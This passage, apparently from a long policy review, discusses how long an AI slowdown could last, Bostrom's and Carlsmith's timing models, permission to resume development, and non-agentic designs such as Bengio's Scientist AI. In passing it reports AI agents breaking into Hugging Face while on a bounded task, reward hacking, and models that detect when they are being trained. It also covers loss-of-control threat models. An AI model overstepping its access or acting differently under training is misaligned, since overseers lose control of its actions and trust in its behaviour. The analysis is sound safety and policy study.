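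A commenter on the announcement proposed going further by destroying many of the chips, the factories that make them and the factories' equipment. The commenter estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the agreement. A member of the Plan A team answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a covert project more powerful. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which gives little advantage when lawful compute is plentiful, might give a large one when there is none. The commenter replied that chips probably wear out after about five years, and that a covert project would have to build robots and factories that others could see.

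### How long governments keep agreements

Arms control shows how long rival states have kept comparable promises.

| Agreement | Period in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I (United States and Soviet Union, later Russia) | 1994–2009 | It expired on schedule, and a successor took effect 14 months later |
| New START (United States and Russia) | 2011–2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |
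| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018, with American participation | The United States withdrew after a change of president |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 to the present | The Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale |

The two START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons for about 30 years, through several changes of leadership. But inspectors visited sites under New START for only nine of its 15 years. The visits stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the war in Ukraine then ended most of the remaining verification. The Iran deal lasted a little over two years after it took effect. It ended because the new American president objected to its terms, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

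The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had little idea of the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, later said he had believed that the United States was cheating too.

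Data centres are like missile silos in that they are large and inspectors can count what is inside, so START is the closer precedent for a limit on them. AI research is more like biology, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building and much of the work has innocent uses. The Soviet biological weapons programme is therefore the closer precedent for a ban on research.

Nuclear treaties could tolerate some cheating. The United States and Russia each kept more than a thousand deployed warheads under New START, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. If a brief breach of an AI agreement could lead to superintelligence, the agreement would have to work much better than START did to last as long.

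AI is also under commercial pressure that long-range missiles were not, since no large industry hoped to sell missiles to the public. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips. ChinaTalk called November's rental rule a landmark, but within about a week it said that politics might prevent the rule's enforcement. For a slowdown to hold, governments would have to resist this pressure every year, including years when nothing had gone wrong.

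### Months, years or decades

A company acting alone can hold the frontier back for months at most. An agreement with inspections between the United States and China could plausibly last three to five years. Covert projects with 1% or 2% of the compute would need about that long to catch up at the historical rate, and the START treaties show that hostile governments can keep an agreement for longer.

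The Plan A team estimates about a 50% chance that its deal would dissolve or become significantly weaker by 2040. If the deal began in 2030 and the risk were the same each year, the annual risk would be about 7%. The deal would then have an 81% chance of lasting three years, 71% of lasting five, 50% of lasting ten and 25% of lasting twenty. The team favours the plan, yet by its estimates political failure is five times as likely as a covert project reaching expert level undetected. Better inspections would help reduce the risk of a covert project, but they would do less to keep a future president or party leader committed to the deal.

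Some people expect a slowdown to hold for much less time. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AIs at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. This objection applies to Plan A because the plan lets the limit on AI capabilities rise, and it is weaker against a halt at today's level.

Others expect a slowdown to last longer. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could alone gain 15 to 30 years. The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry thinks a pause with such a drastic start might last much longer. That commenter also thinks a century of political progress like Europe's since 1926 would leave the world better prepared.

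Limits on the size of training runs could not last for decades if training methods kept improving at the historical rate. One H100 chip would now need about 32 years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halved every eight months, the same chip could train one in about nine hours after ten years of progress. It would need about a week if the halving took 11 months, and about half a year if it took 20. *Introducing Plan A* also warns that no agreement between distrustful states could work once academic hardware was enough to train dangerous AI, since anyone might be hiding such hardware.

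A slowdown of several decades would therefore have to hold back research as well as chips. The most encouraging precedent of that length is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has lost only North Korea. But the treaty lets five powers keep their nuclear weapons and mainly restrains everyone else. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China themselves for decades, whereas each START treaty lasted 15 years.

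## What a slowdown costs and how it would end

Even a slowdown that held for as long as anyone wanted would do some harm. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent wars, some people will die waiting for it. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by enough to outweigh the harm of waiting.

Whether to delay depends on both the size of the risk and how fast research reduces it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 40%. If research will never reduce it, delay gains nothing, and the only choice is whether to build superintelligence at all. If research would reduce it to 30% within a year, waiting is clearly better than building now.

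### Bostrom's model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) calculates the launch date that would be best for people alive today. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which corresponds to a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. A successful launch cuts the yearly risk to about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and so raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97%.

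Waiting can also make the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety work shrinks it at a continuous rate r. With yearly death rates m₀ before launch and m₁ after it, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula follows from comparing the two sides of each further year. If p is the risk at that moment, waiting pays as long as

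r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the yearly fall in AI risk. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well, minus a small term for the year of ordinary life people enjoy while waiting.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
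| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. But many supporters of a slowdown believe both conditions hold for alignment, and in that case the best wait in this table can be a decade or more. The best time to launch in the model can also come while the risk is still high. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it comes when the chance of extinction is about 19%.

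Other assumptions change the dates but not the pattern. For a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Also assuming that life after AGI is twice as good shortens it to 6.7 years, and adding a typical degree of risk aversion brings it back up to 8.4. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the wait.

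Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and work with its help. He therefore prefers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. In his model, if AGI were five years away and the risk were 20%, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and launch it after 1.3 years of study.

Critics reject the model's moral starting point. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he would not endorse the model's moral viewpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics. He also declines to draw policy conclusions from the model alone. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless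 reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Carlsmith's break-even figures

Bostrom uses a yearly risk of death of 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is much too high. About 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, although his own paper puts the toll at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Carlsmith's figure is clearly better for a delay of a few years, but Bostrom's becomes more realistic for delays of several decades, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

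With the corrected value of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. Ageing would shorten the wait somewhat.

Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations. For them, the main drawback of delay is the chance that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, ends civilisation first. He puts this at 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. At that rate, even if safe superintelligence removed every other danger, a delay would be worthwhile if AI risk fell by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith expects safety work to achieve that easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

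He adds that waiting could become more dangerous during a slowdown, for instance if existing AI helped more people make biological weapons. He also uses the rule to argue against some supporters of a pause, who would accept long delays to remove a risk of 1% or less, or would demand something like formal proof before anyone resumed. Standards that high could keep the world exposed to other dangers for very little extra safety.

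### When waiting stops paying

One of Bostrom's scenarios, in which safety work starts fast and then slows, shows how much these figures matter. Suppose AGI has just become available and launching it carries a 50% risk. Safety work shrinks the remaining risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five, and 2% after that. In the table below, the loss from waiting is the yearly background risk multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. This calculation leaves out Bostrom's small credit for ordinary life. The last four columns are in percentage points per year.

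| Years waited | AI risk | Fall in AI risk | Cost at 2.5% (Bostrom) | Cost at 0.75% (deaths today) | Cost at 0.1% (other catastrophes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 8.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.3 | 26% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 6.3 | 20% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 78 | 5% | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile early in the second year at the death rate Bostrom uses, and in the seventh year at today's actual rate. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, waiting remains worthwhile for about 78 years.

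The last figure, 78 years, depends on safety work continuing to remove 2% of the risk each year. If that progress stopped after 6.3 years, waiting longer would gain nothing on any of these views. A slowdown is unlikely to last 78 years anyway, since even the Plan A team gives its own deal only a 50% chance of surviving a decade. So for people who put most weight on the future, the practical limit on waiting is how long the agreement holds.

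### Permission to resume

Nobody can know these numbers in advance, so a fixed date is a poor way to end a slowdown. Bostrom finds that when safety tests are available, the best plan is to launch early if a system keeps passing them and to wait if it keeps failing. Carlsmith likewise prefers requiring permission at each new level of capability over one long pause. Both approaches need someone to judge the evidence, and Carlsmith would let the standard for permission change if, for example, covert projects were catching up.

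Within one country, a regulator could certify new AI systems. A developer would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next system is safe enough, and the regulator would keep any trade secrets in it confidential. Aviation authorities certify aircraft this way without building any themselves, and manufacturers still compete.

Even this is harder than it sounds. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, written by an evaluator at METR, describes METR's recent review of several AI companies. METR had to show how each question related to misalignment, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff checked the answers. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and new considerations emerged when more people could take part. A regulator with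 legal powers could demand more, but it would still have to keep companies' secrets from outside experts who might spot a problem.

The difficulty is much greater between rival states. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable system and submits its safety case to an international body. Some of the staff are Chinese, or might secretly work for China, so American officials will assume that US methods will leak. China would have the same fear about its own submissions. A leak would erase the applicant's lead and help any covert project catch up sooner, which would shorten the slowdown for everyone.

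Carlsmith and Planned Obsolescence between them suggest several ways round the problem:

| Way round | Price |
|---|---|
| Make all research public | The leader gives up its advantage in methods, companies lose very valuable secrets, and covert projects learn everything |
| Give outside auditors limited access | Auditors may miss dangers they did not know to ask about |
| Use AI to check safety cases without revealing them | The tools are unproven, and the checking AI must itself be trustworthy |
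| Appoint a neutral judge | Both sides must trust its staff with their most sensitive secrets |
| Let one country or coalition decide for everyone | Power concentrates, and the risk of war rises |
| Make no provision for resuming | The slowdown has no planned exit, and fewer governments may join |

Plan A calls for publication. The METR evaluator likes this approach because outsiders would not need to know in advance which facts matter, and rival researchers could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule. But the evaluator expects governments to settle for a weaker system of audits and assessors working inside companies. Scher and colleagues accept leaks and the loss of the American lead as drawbacks of their halt, which would last until superintelligence can be developed safely. Their list of approved methods would limit what inspectors learn from medium-sized runs, but not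 what they learn about a new method at the frontier.

Limited access seems most workable for the first steps after a pause, when inspectors could test a finished model without seeing how its developer trained it. As systems become more dangerous, and perhaps better at behaving well during tests, inspectors would need to know more about the training, and states would have to reveal more secrets to continue development.

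There is also a political danger, raised by Bostrom, that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each new group of leaders might be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a little longer. He thinks this risk is greatest for a global ban and smallest for a pause by a single leading company, which would end when a rival caught up. Carlsmith doubts that permanent abstention is possible, because enforcement will be too imperfect. If he is right, and an agreement never grants permission to proceed, whoever ignores the agreement will eventually control development.

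### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Carlsmith's greatest worry about slowdowns is that they may concentrate power. A company that spends its lead on safety adds little to this danger, and neither does a domestic regulator, which can stop a project without controlling any AI. But there is no established neutral body at the international level, and he sees strong pressure towards a single joint project or a single dominant state that enforces the rules with military force. Policing research would also require far more intrusive surveillance than policing chips.

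One reply is that AI concentrates power even without a slowdown. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, point out that companies already use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress accelerates, the same delay could give one company a large advantage over everyone else in hacking or persuasion.

A slowdown would allow time to deal with a danger that solving alignment would not prevent. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* notes that an AI which reliably obeys its owner could help the first person who controls it to take over the world. Solving alignment could even make such a takeover easier. A commenter objects that once alignment is solved, the remaining problem is an ordinary, if very high-stakes, political struggle over whose values the AI serves. The author replies that the most power-hungry people would probably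 win that struggle.

These replies justify slowing down, but not every way of enforcing a slowdown. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. An expiry date makes abuse harder, but it also gives every government a regular opportunity to leave. An agreement for the United States and China to inspect each other concentrates much less power than one that lets either country police the world.

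### Ground lost to authoritarian states

Democracies lead in AI and could lose that lead if they slow down while authoritarian states do not. An international agreement could also end their lead, either by giving rivals time to catch up or by requiring everyone to share methods. Carlsmith thinks people who work on AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss this risk. In the extreme case, an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent dominance.

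Although an agreement could in principle hold every country at its present position, Planned Obsolescence notes that Plan A would probably shrink the American advantage in both methods and compute. Some countries might still accept such a loss because they fear that a rival will seek supremacy, even if they doubt that AI could escape human control.

A democracy's lead in AI is worth little if nobody could control a superintelligence built soon. But if alignment turns out to be easy, a democracy that gave up its lead would have sacrificed a lot to avoid a small danger. Democracies should therefore consider evidence about alignment when deciding how much of their lead to give up.

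### Incentives during a pause

A pause could also discourage the safety work it is meant to allow. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation after the Hugging Face attack between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs. Antra argues that AI is unusually hard to ban because it is useful even in secret, whereas a nuclear weapon does little for its owner unless others know about it. Developers who expect politicians never to end the pause have further reason to break it. Antra expects someone to break a ban on training new AI within three or four years at most, and fears that treating AI systems as enemies would teach them to act like enemies.

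The pause supporter replies that rules could apply only to the most capable models, leaving small companies free to work on alignment. Antra expects actual regulation to be very poor, and argues that even an optimistic 50% chance of good rules would not justify the risk of bad rules that permanently damage alignment prospects. The supporter answers that the odds would be worse if nobody had prepared a plan before the next major incident, but comes away more wary of a pause.

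The objection about secret use is strong, and such use limits how long any pause can last. The effect on safety work depends more on how the pause ends. If a company can resume only after meeting a safety standard, it has a commercial reason to invest in safety. Without a way to earn permission, it has little reason to keep its safety researchers and more reason to lobby for repeal or move elsewhere. If the standard is vague, companies may produce paperwork that satisfies the regulator without making anything safer.

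### A slow climb or a full stop

Supporters of slowdowns disagree about whether developers should keep making AI more capable during one. Plan A would let capabilities keep rising, but over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to its co-author Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). The argument for this is that researchers learn most from systems like those they will eventually have to control. Weaker models may not show the same failures, and stronger ones can help with the research. Carlsmith also wants alignment research on real AI systems to continue, partly because he doubts that a complete stop could last for decades.

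One argument for a full stop is that researchers understand little about the models they already have. They could study those models for years, and they have put little effort into alignment theory that needs no new models. If they got stuck, governments could let development resume. A stop is also easier to define and enforce than a safe rate of progress. And a developer that advances slowly still has to know whether the next step is safe, which is the same judgment needed to end a pause.

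The Hugging Face attack did little damage, yet it revealed a kind of group behaviour among AI agents that researchers could then investigate. Some defenders of a stop therefore overstate their case when they argue that surviving a step in AI development teaches only that the step was survivable. But the attack also showed that a developer can build a system before learning how it will behave, so developing AI slowly is safe only if failures stay small enough to learn from.

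Whether to build the next model depends on how much researchers would learn from it and how risky it would be to build. Suppose research on existing models lowers the eventual risk of catastrophe by one percentage point a year, and research on a slightly stronger model would lower it by three. Over two years, research on the stronger model would lower the risk by four more percentage points, so building it makes sense only if doing so carries less than a 4% risk of catastrophe. The case for pausing is strongest at the start, when researchers can still learn a lot from existing models, and weakens as that research yields less.

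This favours pausing at each level until researchers understand their current systems, then taking a small step. Developers would need permission for every step, so rival states would face the secrecy problem again each time.

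## Whether capable AI can be kept non-agentic

If one kind of AI stayed safe as it grew more capable, developers could keep improving it, and rival states would have to seek permission less often. The main candidate is non-agentic AI, which would let a slowdown apply mainly to agents while people still got many of the benefits of advanced AI. This works only if such AI remains non-agentic as it improves and is useful enough for developers to accept it in place of agents.

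### What makes a system an agent

An agent has goals, plans how to reach them, can act on its plans, and persists long enough to carry them out. A system can have each of these properties to a greater or lesser degree.

| System | Goals | Planning | Power to act | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | None | None | Forecasts that people may act on | None |
| Chatbot | Answers that people approve of | Some, while composing an answer | Text that may influence a user | One conversation, or longer with a memory |
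| Theorem prover | A valid proof | Extensive search | Steps in a proof checker | One problem |
| Coding agent | A finished task | Many steps, revised along the way | Commands, files and often the internet | Hours or days |

A theorem prover may plan better than any person, but it can act only inside a proof checker and starts over with each problem. A chatbot is closer to being an agent than it may seem, since developers can turn one into a coding agent by letting it run commands, keep notes and continue working on its own.

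Goals are the hardest part to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but it acquires one if its developers weight one class twice as heavily as another. A language model trained only to predict text also has no goals by this definition, though later training for human approval usually gives it some.

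Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and his colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has goals, intelligence and the power to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. A system with no goals for the future has no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources. Removing goals therefore addresses misalignment, but the system could still make a serious mistake or be misused, for example to help someone build a weapon.

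### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, removes goals and restricts the power to act, while leaving intelligence unlimited. In the 2025 design, a world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory counts in proportion to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

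so short theories that fit the data count most. Suppose two theories about a drug remain. The first is three bits shorter, which makes it eight times as likely at the outset, but the data are four times as probable under the second. The first theory ends up with two-thirds of the weight. If it implies a 1% chance of serious harm and the second implies 40%, the system answers 14%. A system that kept only the better theory would answer 1%.

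No computer can list every theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both steps. By early 2025, researchers had tested the proposed method for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revises the design. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. For harder questions, an Explainer first generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one.

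Two features of the training should keep goals out of the Predictor. The first is a labelling step that separates established facts from people's claims. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the training data treats as fact only that the society made the claim. The Predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the society made it. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would, and may pick up human motives such as self-preservation. The Predictor would learn to explain what people write without imitating it.

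The second feature is consequence invariance, which means training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers train it on a fixed dataset and may not choose among versions based on their effects in use. They can add those effects to the data for a later training run, but only as evidence about the world.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In this design, ordinary code called the Scaffold determines what happens to the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the Scaffold compares the probability of serious harm with and without the release. If the release would add too much risk, the Scaffold withholds the prediction.

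### The claimed guarantee and the evidence so far

The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add more than an agreed amount of risk even with the Scaffold's checks in place. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

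chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more likely, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the case for safety rests on C and R being small. Nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training points towards harm, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all of them occurring would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

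This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But errors in neural networks often share a cause. A Predictor that never learned how steady flattery can harm a vulnerable person might misjudge all 10,000 replies because of that one gap. Such a Predictor would count as dangerous under the theorem, so R could be far larger than in the example.

The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, interactions among several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of one. Even for a perfect Predictor, it assumes that the released answers would be safe in combination, although many individually harmless answers could add up to something harmful. The paper states what the labelling step must achieve but gives no method for achieving it.

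LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. So far it has published a design and a conditional proof, and the 2026 paper leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work. Bengio told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because AI was advancing faster than expected. It now wants to show that a different training method can avoid reward hacking, in which AI cheats on the measure of its success. This suggests that the full design may not be ready soon.

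### Bounded services and Aguirre's three properties

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of separate AI services. Each would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources, deliver the result and stop. If the task were to design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another might test them in simulation and a third might look for flaws. People would then choose a plan. Developing new services would also be a bounded task, so the collection could keep gaining abilities without any single system having a long-term goal.

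Drexler would let AI services learn from rewards, which Scientist AI rules out for its Predictor. A service rewarded for designing good bridges need not aim to get them built. But agents can still overstep while working on a bounded task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers have also mostly built a few general models and connected them to tools, instead of building the many specialised services that Drexler described.

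In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes avoiding AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. He would still allow agents and general-purpose AI that don't combine all three. For example, a self-driving car could be autonomous and skilled if it did only one thing, and a general system could be highly intelligent if people directed each step. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide most of what people want from AI, including faster science and better medicine.

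Caps on the compute used to train and run AI would provide part of the enforcement. Developers who combined all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care, while those who built weaker or narrower systems would have legal protection. The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could develop them. Aguirre allows that humanity might later choose to build more independent AI, once it has the knowledge and institutions to do so safely. The proposal is therefore an intermediate state and doesn't necessarily rule out such AI permanently.

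### Whether agents would win anyway

The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument against relying on non-agentic tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic point is that a person who must approve every step slows a system down, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage over its rivals. His technical point is that thinking well involves choices, such as which calculation to do next, what data to study and when to use a tool. A system that learns to make these choices well will also answer questions better, so a tool AI that can't make them will be less intelligent as well as less useful.

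Progress since then largely supports Gwern. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how companies reward models for sequences of actions that solve problems with checkable answers. During 2024, the best score on one test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7%. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected autonomous agents, contrary to an older prediction that it would unless someone could make them safe.

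Scientist AI partly addresses the technical half. Its Explainer also chooses what to think about next, but it is trained on how much those choices improve predictions about fixed data. A system can therefore learn to direct its own reasoning without learning to change the world. Bengio and colleagues also hope that a good world model could generate unlimited practice material, much as the rules of Go let AlphaGo learn from games against itself. But the rules of Go are known, and they acknowledge in the 2025 paper that this approach has generally done less well where a system must first learn how its world works.

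*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system that never acts may learn less about causes. Observing that two things occur together does not show which causes the other, and without prior causal assumptions the only way to find out is to intervene. The system's developers would therefore always trail those whose AI can explore. A reasonable reply to the first point is that the scientific record already contains a vast number of experiments, and a Predictor could suggest new ones for people to run. But waiting for people to run them takes time, which again raises Gwern's point about speed.

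Non-agentic AI may become very capable, but the economic objection to it remains largely unanswered. Companies have little reason to prefer it while agents are legal and do more of the work. A slowdown that relies on non-agentic AI would need rules against agents, or at least against the most capable ones.

### How a predictor could become an agent

A short program could turn a predictor into an agent by querying it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action, feeding back the result and repeating. The predictor would do the planning, and the program would supply the goal, the memory and the ability to act. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper. To guard against it, they rely on security, law and a second copy of the AI that checks for dangerous questions.

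These protections help with ordinary customers but are weaker against thieves, because the checks are separate from the Predictor and anyone who steals its weights can run it without the Scaffold. A highly capable predictor would therefore need security as tight as a highly capable agent's. An agent built from the Predictor might at least have no hidden goals beyond the one its user gave it. It could still find a harmful way to satisfy a badly worded request, and the 2025 paper warns that asking for the plan most likely to succeed can recreate the dangers of reward-based training.

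Unintended goals might also arise during training. To predict people, a network has to represent how they plan. It might come to use the same machinery to pursue a goal of its own, and if it also predicted well, the goal would not show up in its training score. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory containing a hidden goal takes extra information to describe, and ten more bits would make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset. Planning toward the goal would also use up computation that the network needs for accurate prediction.

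This reply works better for written theories than for the neural network that evaluates them. Longer theories receive less weight by a known amount, but the same rule need not apply to the network's parameters. A network that contains a planner for predicting people might need only a small change to use it to pursue goals of its own. The 2026 paper accepts that such a planner could exist inside the Predictor and argues only that the dangerous kinds would be rare.

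A third problem is that a prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted AI announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate. A forecast of 2% may also prove accurate, because customers may then leave their money in the bank. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. A predictor rewarded after the event for being right would have the same incentive to make its predictions come true.

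Consequence invariance removes that reward, since nothing that happens after an answer can affect the current training run. But it doesn't determine which of two accurate forecasts about the bank to publish. In the 2026 design, the Scaffold chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. This choice still steers the world, but people can read and change the rule. The 2025 paper's alternative is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This prevents steering, but a traffic forecast made that way may be wrong once drivers have read it.

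Bengio and colleagues test the principle on a point that moves left or right along a line, where each prediction slightly affects the next step. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because it must treat left and right as interchangeable. It could still steer the point towards zero, which looks the same from either direction, so the property rules out many hidden aims but not all. The design requires only the training process to be consequence-invariant, so a Predictor that is still imperfect may lack the property altogether.

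### What a ban on agency would have to prohibit

The leading models in 2026 work as agents. Bengio concedes that most leading laboratories are betting on agents because of pressure for quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). A law against "agentic AI" would have to name something inspectors can observe, and the rule would differ depending on which part of agency it targeted.

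| Rule | What it would stop | What inspectors could examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training by reward for results | New chatbots, provers and coding agents of today's kind | Training code, data and job records | Models that already exist |
| No use of tools without approval | AI that runs commands or browses the web | Traffic leaving the data centre | Programs on a customer's own computer |
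| No lasting memory or long unsupervised runs | Agents that work for days | Usage logs | Many short runs that pass notes to each other |
| No combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Only the most capable agents | Capability tests and compute records | Disputes over what counts as high |

The rule on training is the most fundamental because it concerns where goals come from. It would also cover theorem provers, which are fairly harmless but learn from rewards for valid proofs, so lawmakers would need to exempt systems that can act only in a sealed environment. The rules on tools and memory are easier to explain but also easier to evade. If the program that requests each action from the model runs on a customer's computer, the model's supplier sees only a series of questions. The supplier could look for suspicious patterns, but a patient user could spread the questions over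 several accounts.

Testing a finished model could not replace these rules. The 2026 paper concedes that consequence invariance is hard to confirm from a system's outward behaviour, and that a search for dangerous Predictors can disprove a safety claim but not establish one. A model might also behave differently during training. In experiments with language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, LawZero's researchers found that the models could detect when someone had masked or added noise to their internal signals. Developers sometimes use such masking in training, so a model might infer from it that it is being trained. Inspectors would therefore need the training records, which raises the secrecy problem again. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on its operation.

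A complete ban on agentic AI would take away products that companies already sell, whereas MIRI's limit on training runs would let people keep using existing AI. Companies would find it much easier to accept a narrower rule that allowed today's agents but required any more capable system to be non-agentic. But a customer could connect the new system to an existing agent and use it to choose the agent's next actions, so the rule would also have to cover how existing agents use newer systems.

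## Using AI to police other AI

Any rule against dangerous AI, whether it limits agents or the size of training runs, needs somebody to notice when a developer breaks it. Non-agentic AI might do much of this monitoring. A system with no goals of its own would read far more evidence than human inspectors can, and estimate how likely it is that someone is building or already running a dangerous AI. People or institutions would then decide how to respond. Because the system would need neither goals nor power over the world, a flaw in it should lead to bad estimates rather than a takeover.

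The idea is older than today's language models. In a 2007 talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), James Hughes called on governments and security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures for machine minds, building on the networks that already responded to computer viruses.

### From the AI Nanny to the guardrail

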